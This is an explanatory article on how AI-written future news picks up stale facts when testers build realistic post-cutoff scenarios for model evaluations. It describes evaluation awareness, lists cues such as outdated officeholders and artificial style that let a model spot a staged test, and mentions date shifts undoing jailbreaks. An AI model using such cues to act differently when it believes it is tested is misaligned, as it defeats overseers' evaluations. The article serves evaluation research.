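# Stale facts in AI-written future news: how they arise in model tests and how to remove them

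## What counts as an anachronism in invented future news

A large language model learns from text that ends at a training cutoff, a date its developer usually states. According to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, a help page for Claude users, a model may not be aware of events after its cutoff. People go on using a model for months or years, so some tests check whether it behaves differently when its prompt indicates that time has passed. The tester compares the behaviour of this tested model with and without news from after the cutoff in its prompt. Real news runs out at today's date, so a second model, the generator, often writes the articles. The date an article gives as its own is the scenario date. If the generator's knowledge is old, its articles contain anachronisms. An anachronism is either a fact presented as current that was once true but no longer is at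 the scenario date, or the omission of a development that the article would have to reflect.

Developers test a model before release, but the public uses it later, when the world has changed. A model that behaved well only when the date looked familiar would pass the tests and misbehave after release. Invented news from after the model's cutoff lets testers simulate part of that later world, but only if the model believes the articles are real. Otherwise they measure how the model handles fiction, or how it behaves once it has recognised a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Realism matters here because the test has to deceive the model. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), a study of automated audits, left out an exercise in which a model works out its own knowledge cutoff, because the auditor had no need to deceive the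 model and realism was therefore irrelevant.

Behaviour varies with the date even in unmodified models. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) changed only the date in the system prompt, the text a model receives before the user's message, and ran six models on four benchmarks. Between two plausible dates from 2024 to 2026, a median of 6.6% of test items switched between right and wrong. Most of the switches cancelled out, so accuracy changed by only about two percentage points. On one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, changing the date also undid 15–32% of the jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety training) that the researchers had reproduced. *Dating the Model* (2026) also reports date effects, on question sets in which a checking model found no items with time-dependent answers. Testers have reason to supply more than a date, however, because in *Do Language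 Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026), a date alone shifted the year that models stated to the intended one in 94.6% of trials, but shifted the year implied by their verb tenses in only 1.7%.

### Four dates and three orderings

Four dates determine whether an article contains an anachronism and whether the tested model can catch it. The generator's cutoff limits what it can write from memory, and the tested model's cutoff limits what it can check from memory. The day of writing limits what anyone can know. A person can look up information available by that day, and so can a generator with retrieval, which is software that searches for documents and adds them to the model's prompt before it writes. The scenario date is when the article's facts have to hold.

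For example, somebody might prepare a test on 20 November 2026 using articles dated March 2029. GPT-6 Astra writes the articles. Its knowledge cutoff is 30 April 2026, according to OpenAI's reference page *GPT-6 Astra*. The tested model is Claude Opus 5.5, whose cutoff is June 2026 according to Anthropic's *Models overview*.

- Up to the end of April 2026, both models can know what happened.
- In May and June 2026, only the tested model can. Without retrieval the generator writes as if those two months had not happened, and the tested model may notice.
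- From July to 20 November 2026, neither model has any data. If something changed in those months and the article keeps to the old state, the article is wrong, but the tested model cannot catch it from memory.
- After 20 November 2026, nobody knows. A tester can fault the article only where it breaks with something already settled, such as a term of office or a sporting calendar.

Stated cutoffs are approximations. Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Opus 4.5* lists two for that model, May 2025 for reliable knowledge and August 2025 for training data. A model's own answer about its cutoff can be less reliable. *LLMLagBench* (2025) placed the boundary for xAI's Grok-4 at late 2024, in line with xAI's statement, while the model answered November 2023. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 answered January 2026 on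 most days and the end of August 2026 on six others. The effective cutoff, the date up to which tests show that a model has knowledge of a given kind of event, is the one that matters in practice.

*The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) treats a fact as a list of holders, each with a start and an end date, like the governors of a state. The fact has drifted for a model if the holder at the model's cutoff is no longer the holder now. This definition also covers future news if the scenario date replaces "now". The generator writes a stale fact when it names the holder at its own cutoff but someone else holds the post by the scenario date. The tested model can catch this error from memory if the change came before the tested model's cutoff.

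Models also get facts wrong that their training data covered. Llama 2, with a cutoff of September 2022, answered that Toshiba owned the computer brand Dynabook in 2020, but Sharp owned it then. Elbadry and colleagues use the word "anachronism" only for mistakes of this kind, a narrower sense than the one used here. Because models make these mistakes, no ordering of the cutoffs completely rules out visible errors.

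| Generator's cutoff, compared with the tested model's | Example | Errors that the tested model can catch from memory | Errors that it cannot catch from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | GPT-6 Astra (April 2026) writes for Claude Opus 5.5 (June 2026) | Old facts that changed between the two cutoffs, and slips on older facts | Old facts that changed after the tested model's cutoff |
| Equal | Claude Sonnet 5.5 writes for Claude Opus 5.5 (both June 2026) | Slips only | Old facts that changed after the shared cutoff |
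| Later | Claude Opus 5.5 (June 2026) writes for Claude Opus 4.5 (August 2025) | Slips on changes from before August 2025 | Old facts that changed after August 2025, whether the generator slipped or had no data |

A generator trained on more recent data than the tested model can include true news that the tested model has not seen. This news is not an error, but the tested model may treat it as invented.

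### Wrong against the world, and visible to the tested model

A tester can therefore judge an article by two standards. The article is wrong if a well-informed reader on the scenario date would find a false statement or a gap in it. An error is visible if the tested model can recognise it, either from memory or by reasoning. The two standards often give different results, and the threat to the test comes from visible errors.

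Suppose an article dated 20 November 2026 calls Claude Opus 5 Anthropic's current Opus model. That was true in late August, when Anthropic's documentation described Opus 5 in those words. By November the company listed Opus 5.5 in its place, so the article is wrong. A tested model with a June 2026 cutoff has no data from either month, so nothing in its training data shows that the statement is false.

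A tested model can also reject an article that is true in every detail. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release on 18 November 2025 and could not get it to accept that the year was 2025, even by showing it news articles. According to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, its replies listed "dead giveaways" of forgery in genuine images, and it accepted the date only after Karpathy switched on its search tool. When another user had it edit a factual newsletter from the same month, its reasoning, quoted in *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, treated the text as "a purely fictional scenario", and the model did not accept that GPT-5 existed. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* reports that, with the system date set to 12 February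 2026, the model took mentions of a second Trump term and Vice President JD Vance in search results as signs of "alternate reality or satire".

These reports come from individual users of one model and do not show how often the problem occurs. The last user adds that Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer eventually. Still, the reports show that accuracy is not enough to make an article believable.

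Other models make the opposite mistake. In the forecasting experiments of *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026), models followed a fabricated news article placed in their prompt, and *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) describes a forecasting model that cited invented articles as "recent confirmed developments". By contrast, when Zheng, Shao and colleagues questioned Llama-3.1-8B about simulated events of the 2030s in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026), it declined to answer 72.53% of the time, even when given the relevant facts. All of this evidence is indirect, because a model can base a forecast on an article and still behave as though somebody were testing it.

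A model can detect some errors by reasoning alone. If an article dated March 2029 has Donald Trump still president of the United States, a model can infer the error without any data from 2029, using only the start of his term, its fixed length and the date on the article. The order of the two models' cutoffs gives little protection here, since the relevant facts may predate both cutoffs by years. Checking the officeholder's name on the day of writing doesn't help either, because the name is correct in November 2026.

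### The kinds of anachronism

Nobody appears to have published a count of these errors in synthetic future news, so the categories below are based on examples, some of them invented.

The simplest anachronism is an outdated officeholder. When Elbadry and colleagues asked Llama 2 who governs Pennsylvania in 2024, it answered Wolf, the governor at its cutoff, although Shapiro had succeeded him. An article can also present a defunct or superseded product as current. For example, one dated November 2026 might introduce Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic now classes as a legacy model, as the company's newest. Describing a scheduled event as upcoming after its date has passed is also an anachronism. The football World Cup in North America ended in July 2026, so an article from that November about teams preparing for it is wrong.

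A missed development is harder to find, because every sentence in the article may be true. For example, a December 2025 survey of the technology stocks held by Warren Buffett's firm, Berkshire Hathaway, would be wrong to leave out Alphabet, an investment that made headlines that November.

An anachronism is hardest to pin to a single sentence when nothing in the invented world has changed. Ten headlines dated 2029 might each concern a company, quarrel or product that was already in the news in 2025. Each headline is defensible by itself, but together they describe four years in which no new company, quarrel or product made the news. The simulated events that Zheng and colleagues built for 2030 to 2035 mix existing entities with new ones, such as an invented Typhoon Kael. They also keep what people already know about the future, such as the venue of a scheduled tournament.

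Outright fabrication is a different fault from anachronism. Llama 2 named Tuchel as the coach of the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, a post he had once held. For the Croatian club NK Lokomotiva it named Bilić, who is not on the list of coaches that Elbadry and colleagues compiled. They call the first answer stale recall and the second confabulation. Future news requires some fabrication, which does harm only where it contradicts what the tested model has learned.

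Zheng and colleagues estimated how much altered facts can conflict with existing text. Older test sets for knowledge updating use counterfactual edits, such as moving the United Kingdom from Europe to Oceania. For each altered fact, the researchers counted the Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject and its original partner, such as the United Kingdom and Europe. In MQuAKE-CF, one of the counterfactual sets, 38.43% of the pairs appear together in at least 1,000 articles, compared with 0.39% in the researchers' own set of plausible future events. An invented typhoon contradicts almost nothing in a model's training data. A stale fact conflicts only with text written after the change, so the same sentence can clearly contradict one tested model's training data but not another's.

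Artificial style is a separate problem. Stock phrases and oddly neat quotations can reveal that an article is invented even if all its facts are current, and correcting a president's name does not remove them. In the February 2026 case, Gemini's reasoning listed the names of two sources, "Ocean State Media" and "SpaceForce.mil", among its "red flags", along with the dates. So a tester cannot assume that a stale fact caused a model's disbelief.

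### An invented article with its errors marked

The article below is invented. Suppose a generator wrote it on 20 November 2026 for a tested model with a cutoff of June 2026.

> WASHINGTON, 14 March 2029 – President Donald Trump met with the heads of several technology companies at the White House on Wednesday. Anthropic demonstrated Claude Opus 4.5, its newest model. Officials hope to use such systems to protect visitors to the Los Angeles Olympics, which open in July. The guests also discussed tariffs and chip exports, the two subjects that have occupied the White House since 2025.

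| Words or gap | Kind | How the tested model can recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| "President Donald Trump" | Outdated officeholder | By reasoning: a four-year term that began in January 2025 is over |
| "Claude Opus 4.5, its newest model" | Superseded product | From memory: Anthropic had released several later models by June 2026 |
| "the Los Angeles Olympics, which open in July" | Scheduled event still described as upcoming | By reasoning: the organisers set the Games for July 2028 |
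| No trace of the 2028 election or of a new administration | Missed development | By reasoning: the election calendar is fixed |
| The subjects of 2025, and no unfamiliar name anywhere | World in which nothing has changed | By a weak inference, since one quiet day proves little |

Changing the name in the first sentence would fix only the first row. A White House report written less than eight weeks after an inauguration would still have to show that the administration is new. Whether the product error can be caught depends on the reader. Claude Opus 4.5 itself could not catch it from memory, because Anthropic released the model in November 2025, three months after its training data ended.

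## Why a model told the new date still writes old facts

The easiest remedy for outdated articles is to tell the model the date. A tester who needs news for 3 March 2027 can write "Today is 3 March 2027" at the top of the prompt. The article will probably carry the right date, but the facts the model learned in training can be no newer than the latest training data and are often older.

### What a date can do to a stored fact

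A language model stores what it learns in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts to improve the model's predictions of the next word in its training text. If thousands of documents call somebody the governor of a state, training strengthens the link between the office and that name. The weights stop changing when training ends. A prompt only gives the model more text to continue, so a date in the prompt can make a stored name more or less probable but can't add a new name to the weights.

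Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 5.5 after GPT-6 Astra's cutoff. If the prompt gives the date as 3 March 2027, Astra could infer that Anthropic has probably replaced the models in Astra's training data. But it could not derive the name "Claude Opus 5.5" from the date, and without retrieval it could only guess.

The year in a prompt affects which stored name a model produces, and Elbadry and colleagues traced how. They used pairs of questions that differed only in the year, such as 2016 and 2024, and had different right answers. They copied activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes on the way to its answer, from one run into the other, one layer and one position at a time, and measured how far this restored the first run's answer. In Llama-2 and Mistral, the early layers carry the year over to the words that name the organisation or place, and the middle layers then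 select among the stored holders of the post. In the four models with later cutoffs, the information gathers at the position where the answer begins. The year therefore works like a search key. A model whose training ended in 2024 has no entry for a date in 2027, but it usually still produces a name.

That name is often not even the latest one in the training data, probably in part because older periods fill more of the text. A prime minister who took office two months before the cutoff has two months of news coverage in the data, while a predecessor may have several years of it. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted how often each year appears in phrases such as "In 2015" in the training data of OLMo 2, a family of open models with a cutoff of December 2023. The most frequent year was 2008 in the general web text of the first training stage and 2010 in the smaller, curated second stage. They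 counted years, not officeholders, so their results support this explanation only indirectly.

### Dates in the past

A date instruction works better when the right answer is already in the weights. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) told models to behave as if their knowledge ended at an earlier date. Asked for the US president with a cutoff in 2022, a model should name Joe Biden, not Donald Trump. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B changed their answers as instructed on about 82.5% of the 675 factual questions. On 303 words that are new or have changed their meaning, such as "TikTok", they moved towards the older sense about 70.0% of the time.

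The same models succeeded on only about 19.2% of 689 questions where the date mattered indirectly. One question asked for the year of the Tokyo Olympics with a cutoff of 2018. The right answer is 2020, because nobody in 2018 knew that a pandemic would delay the Games to 2021. The instruction does not mention the pandemic, so the model has to work out which of its facts depend on the pandemic.

Future news requires a similar inference in the other direction. A generator told that it is March 2029 has to work out which of its facts, such as the president's name, must have expired by then. Models trained to reason at length before answering may do this better. On the indirect questions, DeepSeek-R1 reached 70–72% and OpenAI's o3 48–53%, compared with 12–20% for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. However, Gao and colleagues tested only earlier dates. A generator that correctly removes the old president's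 name also still lacks the new president's name.

The wording of the prompt also matters. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models write a short statement before answering. In one version the model restated its supposed cutoff, and in another it recalled relevant facts with their years. Doing both, in that order, raised the share of correct answers to the indirect questions from 50.5% to 66.4% for GPT-4o and from 39.0% to 58.6% for Llama-3.3-70B. Telling GPT-4o to think step by step lowered its share to 25.1%. The researchers suspect that unguided reasoning brings up facts from after the supposed cutoff.

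The absolute rates depend heavily on the setup. With the same basic prompt and criterion for success, GPT-4o scored 14.4% on the indirect questions in the experiment by Gao and colleagues and 56.7% in the one by Asai and colleagues. The latter kept only questions that all their models answered correctly without a date instruction. The instruction also fails on some direct questions. Asai and colleagues took 900 historical events that Llama-3.3-70B could date correctly, set the supposed cutoff between zero and nine years before each event, and asked whether the event had ever occurred. The model correctly answered that it had not in 72.0% of cases with the basic prompt and 89.5% with both added statements.

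A tester could adapt this method to future news by having the generator restate the scenario date and list dated facts before it writes. The list would still stop at the generator's cutoff, but it would show a person which facts the generator is about to treat as current. Asai and colleagues did not test dates in the future.

Language models do not reliably match a date to the right fact, even when the fact is long settled. Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2025), in *Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, tested this with TimeStress, a dataset they built from 2,003 well-known facts that had stopped being true before 2021. For each fact, they gave a model the same question and answer with a correct date and with a wrong one, and checked which date made the answer more probable. For example, "Barack Obama" should be more probable after "In 2011, who was the president of the USA?" than after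 the same question about 1998.

The five best of the 18 models preferred the correct date in 72–83% of comparisons. A stricter measure counts only the facts on which a model never prefers a wrong date. The best model, instruction-tuned Gemma-2-27B, scored 6%. Because one error is enough to fail a fact, this score makes the models look worse than they would in ordinary use. But some errors were large, even on facts where a model chose correctly in at least 95% of comparisons. Of the wrong dates preferred on those facts, 28% were further from the middle of the true period than the length of that period. For Obama's eight years in office, that means a date before 2005 or after 2021.

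The full dates in news articles add a further difficulty. Ammar Khodja and colleagues found that a model that made no mistakes on a fact at one level of detail, such as whole years, still made mistakes at another, such as exact days, in 38% of cases. Explaining in the prompt that a year consists of months and a month of days reduced this only to 32%. The experiment measured probabilities, not written answers, so these rates do not translate directly into errors per article.

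### The year a model states and the year its verbs imply

A generator can also give the new date correctly but keep writing as if it were earlier. Van Adrichem and colleagues measured these two behaviors separately. Their declarative year is the year a model gives when prompted for the current one. To find it, they used ten prompts, such as "As of today, what is the year?", took the model's most probable answer to each, and rounded the average.

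The associative year is the point at which the model's verbs switch from the past tense to the present or future. The model receives the fragment "In 1960 there", or the same fragment with another year, and the researchers compare the probabilities of the possible next words:

associative year = the first year *y* for which P("was" or "were") < P("is", "are" or "will") after "In *y* there"

If the model switches tense at 2023, it writes about 2022 in the past tense and 2023 in the present or future tense, whatever year it gives when asked.

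The associative year and the declarative year come from different stages of training. The associative year forms during pre-training, the first phase on general text, and is close enough to the end of that text to serve as an estimate of the cutoff. The declarative year becomes stable only during fine-tuning, when developers train the model on example instructions and answers. The researchers shifted all the years in the fine-tuning data of eight small models by a fixed amount, such as 35 years. The declarative year shifted by almost exactly that amount in all eight models, but the associative year reached its target in only one.

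They then tried the remedy described at the start of this section. The system prompt read "The current year is", followed by one of 351 target years from 1900 to 2250. An OLMo 2 model with one billion parameters stated the target year in 50.7% of cases before fine-tuning with this kind of system prompt and 94.6% after. Its associative year matched the target in only 1.4% of cases before fine-tuning and 1.7%, or about six of the 351 years, after. Only exact matches counted, but most misses were large because the associative year always stayed between 2019 and 2030.

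That range does include dates a tester might want. The small model switched tenses at exactly 2029 when told the year was 2029, but at 2024 when told it was 2041. It may therefore be easier to get a model to adopt a near-future date than the overall rate suggests, although a handful of matches in one small model is weak evidence.

Larger and newer models did better on average, but not consistently. The table shows the share of the 351 target years that each model matched exactly without extra training.

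| Model | Stated year matched the prompt | Verb tense matched the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma3-4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma3-12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma3-27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 53.3% |

Model size alone does not explain the results. Gemma3-27B did worse than Gemma3-12B on both measures. Qwen3.5-9B always stated the right year but almost never changed its verbs to match. A tester who asks the generator for today's date and gets the right answer therefore learns little about how it will write.

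Verb tense matters most directly for scheduled events. A generator that still uses tenses as if it were 2024 may write that a tournament "will" take place in 2026 in an article dated 2027. For officeholders and products, tense is only indirect evidence. There is some reason to expect facts about them to resist a new date in a similar way, because van Adrichem and colleagues found that a model gets from a year to a tense in much the same way as it gets from a subject to a fact about it. They found no such consistent pathway for the stated year. When they edited the weights directly, they could move either the stated year or the year implied by tense close to its target, but the other stayed roughly where it was.

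### The most recent answer a model recalls

In an appendix, van Adrichem and colleagues tested facts directly with 18 questions whose answers change regularly, such as the host of the latest Winter Olympics, the latest winner of the Nobel Peace Prize and the prime minister of the United Kingdom. They phrased each question in three ways and graded the answers by hand. They tested OLMo 2 models with one and seven billion parameters, each in a base version (pre-trained only) and a fine-tuned version. An answer counted as current if it was right for 2023, the year the models' training data ended.

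The base models gave the current answer to 4% of the prompts. They named a former holder of the title for 81%, and somebody or something that had never held it for 15%. The fine-tuned models refused to answer 54% of the prompts, gave the current answer to 25% and made up 5% of their answers.

These prompts contained no date, so the experiment shows the models' default behavior, not how they respond to a date instruction. When asked for the most recent holder their training data could cover, the base models usually named an earlier one. For example, the answer that PyeongChang was the latest Winter Olympics host went out of date in early 2022, well before these models' cutoff. A generator that does the same would produce articles that are more out of date than its stated cutoff suggests.

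The refusal results are harder to apply to news writing. A fine-tuned model that declines to name the current prime minister when asked directly may still name one in an article, because an article without names looks unfinished. Van Adrichem and colleagues did not test this. Both OLMo models are small, and larger models may recall recent officeholders more reliably.

Another of their experiments suggests that a model can have information about an event and still use the wrong tense for it. They started sentences about 29 events from 2010 to 2028 without naming the year, for example "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". All four models favored the past tense throughout, even for events years after their cutoff. The wording of a sentence can therefore outweigh what the model has learned about dates, and the model may describe a future event as past or a past event as future.

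### Old names, invented names and the generator's confidence

The study by Elbadry and colleagues contains 3,511 questions that a model could not have answered from its training data. They cover 1,342 facts of four kinds: heads of government, head coaches, chairs of organisations, and owners. The researchers took the holders and their exact dates from Wikidata, a public database, as it stood on 27 April 2026. They tested six models with two to nine billion parameters and cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024.

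For facts that had changed since a model's cutoff, the paper sorted the wrong answers by the name the model gave. Its detailed rules count an answer as stale recall only if the person named had already left the post by the cutoff. Answers naming someone who held the post at the cutoff but has since been replaced go in a separate category. The table gives the number of answers of each kind, with confabulations in the last column.

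| Model and cutoff | Holder already gone at the cutoff | Holder at the cutoff, since replaced | Name not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, September 2022 | 190 | 165 | 864 |
| Mistral-7B, September 2023 | 58 | 46 | 395 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, December 2023 | 76 | 81 | 332 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, June 2024 | 18 | 19 | 226 |
| Gemma-2-9B, June 2024 | 71 | 56 | 135 |
| Gemma-2-2B, June 2024 | 41 | 29 | 187 |

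Across the six models, 454 of the 850 outdated names were already out of date at the model's own cutoff, which fits the OLMo results. But names from outside the list outnumber outdated ones in every model, whereas the OLMo base models mostly gave real older answers. The difference probably comes from the questions. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked about US presidents and Nobel prizes, while Elbadry and colleagues also asked about the coaches of minor football clubs, about whom a small model may have learned little.

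For synthetic news, this would mean that the writing model tends to give prominent positions an outdated officeholder and obscure positions an invented one. The outdated names are a greater risk to the test because the tested model is more likely to recognise them as wrong.

A tester might hope that the generator is less sure of its outdated facts, so that software could flag the doubtful ones. To test this, Elbadry and colleagues used a standard measure called AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Take one question at random whose answer has changed since the cutoff and one whose answer has not. The AUROC is the probability that a given score is higher for the changed one, counting ties as half:

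AUROC = P(score of changed > score of unchanged) + ½ P(the two scores are equal)

A value of 1 means the score always ranks the pair correctly, and 0.5 is chance. Measures of confidence and related methods averaged between 0.49 and 0.57 over the six models. These methods included the probability of the answer's words, the agreement between repeated answers, and existing detectors that use a model's activations to look for error or uncertainty.

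These averages may understate how useful confidence is. Depending on the model, 50% to 84% of the 3,511 answers were wrong even though the facts had not changed. If the questions used for the AUROC had a similar mix, low confidence would have been common in both groups, and even a good detector of wrong answers would have scored close to 0.5.

The researchers also measured entropy, which is low when a model puts most of its probability on one next word and high when it spreads the probability over many. Average entropy was 1.12 for correct answers, 1.99 for stale recall and 2.93 for confabulation, so it helps to tell them apart. But flagging answers above the 80th percentile of entropy missed 55% of the stale ones, and about 31% of stale answers had lower entropy than the median correct answer. Software that flags uncertain names would therefore catch more of the invented names, which do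 less harm, and miss more than half of the old ones.

Generating several drafts and keeping the names they agree on would not solve this either. Elbadry and colleagues explain that a model that has stored an outdated name tends to retrieve it every time, so methods based on agreement rate that name as reliable. They did not test whether asking the model to say in words how sure it is helps.

The activations contain a usable signal of whether a fact has changed. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations, to tell changed facts from unchanged ones. It reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.95 on facts it had not seen in training. These values come only from questions about years after the cutoff. Facts can only have changed in those years, so if earlier years were included, a probe could succeed just by using the year in the question.

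A further check compared pairs of models on identical questions about facts that had changed between their cutoffs. The model with the earlier cutoff had the higher probe score with a probability of 97.5% to 99.8%, depending on the pair. The same sentence can thus be outdated for one model and current for another, and the probe detects the difference.

No probe can detect an event that happened after the training data ended. Elbadry and colleagues interpret the signal as competition between several people the model has stored as holders of the same post. If they are right, a high score means that the model has several candidates for a post, and somebody would still have to look up who holds it now. The models also appear to make little use of the signal. When the researchers removed it from Llama-2's activations, none of 300 answers changed.

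Such a probe requires access to the generator's activations, which companies do not offer to customers of closed models such as GPT-6 Astra. It is also unknown whether the probe would work on models of that size, since the largest model in the study had nine billion parameters. None of the experiments in this section used a frontier model from 2026, so a generator that a tester would choose today may make fewer errors. It may recall the last holder before its cutoff more reliably and reason better about what must have changed since, but it still needs another source for the new names.

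## Choosing a generator that knows more recent events than the tested model

A newer model is one source of new names. If the generator's training data runs later than the tested model's, the tested model can recognize the generator's mistakes from memory only when they involve facts covered by the tested model's own training data. A tester has to know the effective cutoffs of both models to choose such a generator.

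### Old copies in the training data

The idea of an effective cutoff comes from Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*. They defined it for one resource at a time, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version of that resource that a model matches most closely. To find it, they took about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, collected the version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023, and computed each model's perplexity on all of them. Perplexity is low when a model finds a text easy to predict. For a text of *N* words (strictly, words or parts of words) it is

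perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) × Σ ln P(word *i* given the words before it) )

The month whose versions have the lowest average perplexity is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

Three families of open models, Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J, best matched Wikipedia versions from March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in their training data. The training data for RedPajama, an open model from 2023, included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the model best matched versions from mid-2019.

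The cause was the rest of the training data. Most of RedPajama's text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and a 2023 crawl still picks up pages copied from Wikipedia in 2016. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data were versions from before 2023. The software developers use to remove duplicates missed near-copies that differed only in spacing or citation numbers, and sometimes missed exact copies. Falcon-RW's developers excluded Wikipedia's own site, but the model still matched Wikipedia from around January 2020 because other sites had copied the text.

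Removing duplicates can also make the problem worse. The developers of the Pile, the dataset used to train the three models that matched March 2020, deliberately included the recent Wikipedia copy three times. A version of Pythia trained without those repeats had an earlier effective cutoff because the older web copies made up a larger share of its training data.

The models in this study are old, and developers may prepare their data differently now. The mechanism still matters for facts about officeholders and products, because pages that name a minister stay on the web after the minister leaves. A model that has its lowest perplexity on Wikipedia from mid-2019 may still have learned a good deal about 2022, because the lowest perplexity shows which period dominates the data and is a poor guide to the last event the model can recall.

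### What a developer's date leaves open

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that developers publish a cutoff to warn users when answers may become unreliable, not to guarantee that the model knows nothing later. The date may cover only pre-training, and the human ratings that developers collect afterwards can add newer information. Some developers, such as Mistral, state no date.

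A stated cutoff date can therefore be too late or too early, and each error harms a test differently. If the generator's knowledge ends before its stated cutoff, it writes more outdated facts than the tester expects. If the tested model's knowledge extends past its stated cutoff, it can recognize more of those facts as outdated.

Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *NEOQA*, found that GPT-4 Turbo's knowledge of the news dropped off about nine months before its stated cutoff. Before building their own test set from invented events, they gave the model weekly multiple-choice news quizzes from June 2022 to September 2024, with no documents to consult. Its accuracy fell sharply around March 2023, although OpenAI stated a cutoff of December 2023. On later quizzes, the model still beat the 25% expected from guessing among four options, probably because common sense ruled some of them out.

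Evidence that a model has learned about events after its stated cutoff is weaker. Paleka and colleagues asked a GPT-4o version with a stated cutoff of October 2023 when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023. It answered that it knew of no meeting. When the system prompt claimed a cutoff of November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They could not confirm that the model had learned this from later data, because the press was already discussing a November visit in October and the model may have guessed.

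A model's release date is a firmer limit on what its weights can contain, but the system prompt can add newer facts. The system prompt for Anthropic's Claude app, for example, reportedly included Donald Trump's January 2025 inauguration, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. A tester who wants to know which stale facts the tested model can catch should therefore also read its system prompt.

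Stated cutoff dates are still informative. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) scored models' forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. GPT-5.1's score rose by about 0.13 at its cutoff of September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2's by about 0.17 at its cutoff of January 2025. Human forecasters scored about the same on questions from before and after the cutoffs (0.232 and 0.243), which indicates that the questions were about equally hard and that each model's knowledge did fall off at its stated date. However, a sharp drop in performance at that date does not show how complete the model's knowledge was just before it.

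### Measuring where knowledge ends

*LLMLagBench* estimates cutoffs from questions about dated news events. The researchers had a model extract about 8,400 questions from news reports of 2021 to 2025 and kept 1,713, roughly seven for each week. They rejected questions a model could answer from a calendar or earlier news. One question they kept was about who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. The model that extracted the questions also graded how well each answer matched the reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 2, and its grades agreed well with those of two human annotators.

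The researchers then sorted the grades by event date and ran an algorithm to find changepoints, the dates where the average grade shifts abruptly. It divides the series into segments with similar grades and applies a penalty for each extra division, so that not every fluctuation becomes a boundary. The table compares the algorithm's results with the date each developer stated and the date each model gave when asked.

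| Model | Stated by the developer | Given by the model | Measured changepoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024 and June 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023 and May 2024 |
| Gemma 3 4B | August 2024 | November 2023 | January 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
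| GPT-4o (August 2024) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | December 2023 | March 2023 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | None | July 2024 | July 2024 |

GPT-4o's stated cutoff, measured cutoff and own answer agree. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the measured cutoff is ten months before the stated one, and the model's own answer is two years earlier still. Model size also matters. Google gives one cutoff for both Gemma 3 models, but the smaller model's changepoint comes four months before the larger model's last changepoint, and the smaller model's average grade was low throughout. A tester who picks the small, cheap model in a family as the generator may get one with much less knowledge than the shared cutoff suggests.

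Claude Sonnet 4 has two changepoints. Its average grade was 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. The second changepoint fits Anthropic's stated date. The researchers suggest that the first may mark the end of an initial round of training, with only selective additions after it.

Their own results give reason for doubt, because at least twelve other models, from eight developers, also have a changepoint in February 2023. Eight developers are unlikely to have all ended a round of training in the same month. The questions may have become harder at that point, or the web pages that all developers collect may have changed, and neither explanation is specific to Anthropic's training. However, xAI's Grok-3 shows no drop in that month, so harder questions cannot have affected every model equally.

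Refusals are a second source of error. The prompt told models to write "I don't know" when they did not know an answer, and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 99% of the questions after its last changepoint. Its measured cutoff of June 2024 might therefore be when it stops answering, and its knowledge might continue towards the stated cutoff of January 2025. This matters most for the tested model, because a model that declines to name a minister might still recognise the wrong name in an article.

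Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate a model's training cutoff without asking it about facts. They use the associative year, at which the model's verbs switch from past to present or future tense. Across 13 base models, this estimate missed the cutoff by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 years for the perplexity method of Cheng and colleagues. A version of the tense prompt that also names a month missed by 0.75 years on average, although for OLMo2-7B it gave January 2029, five years too late.

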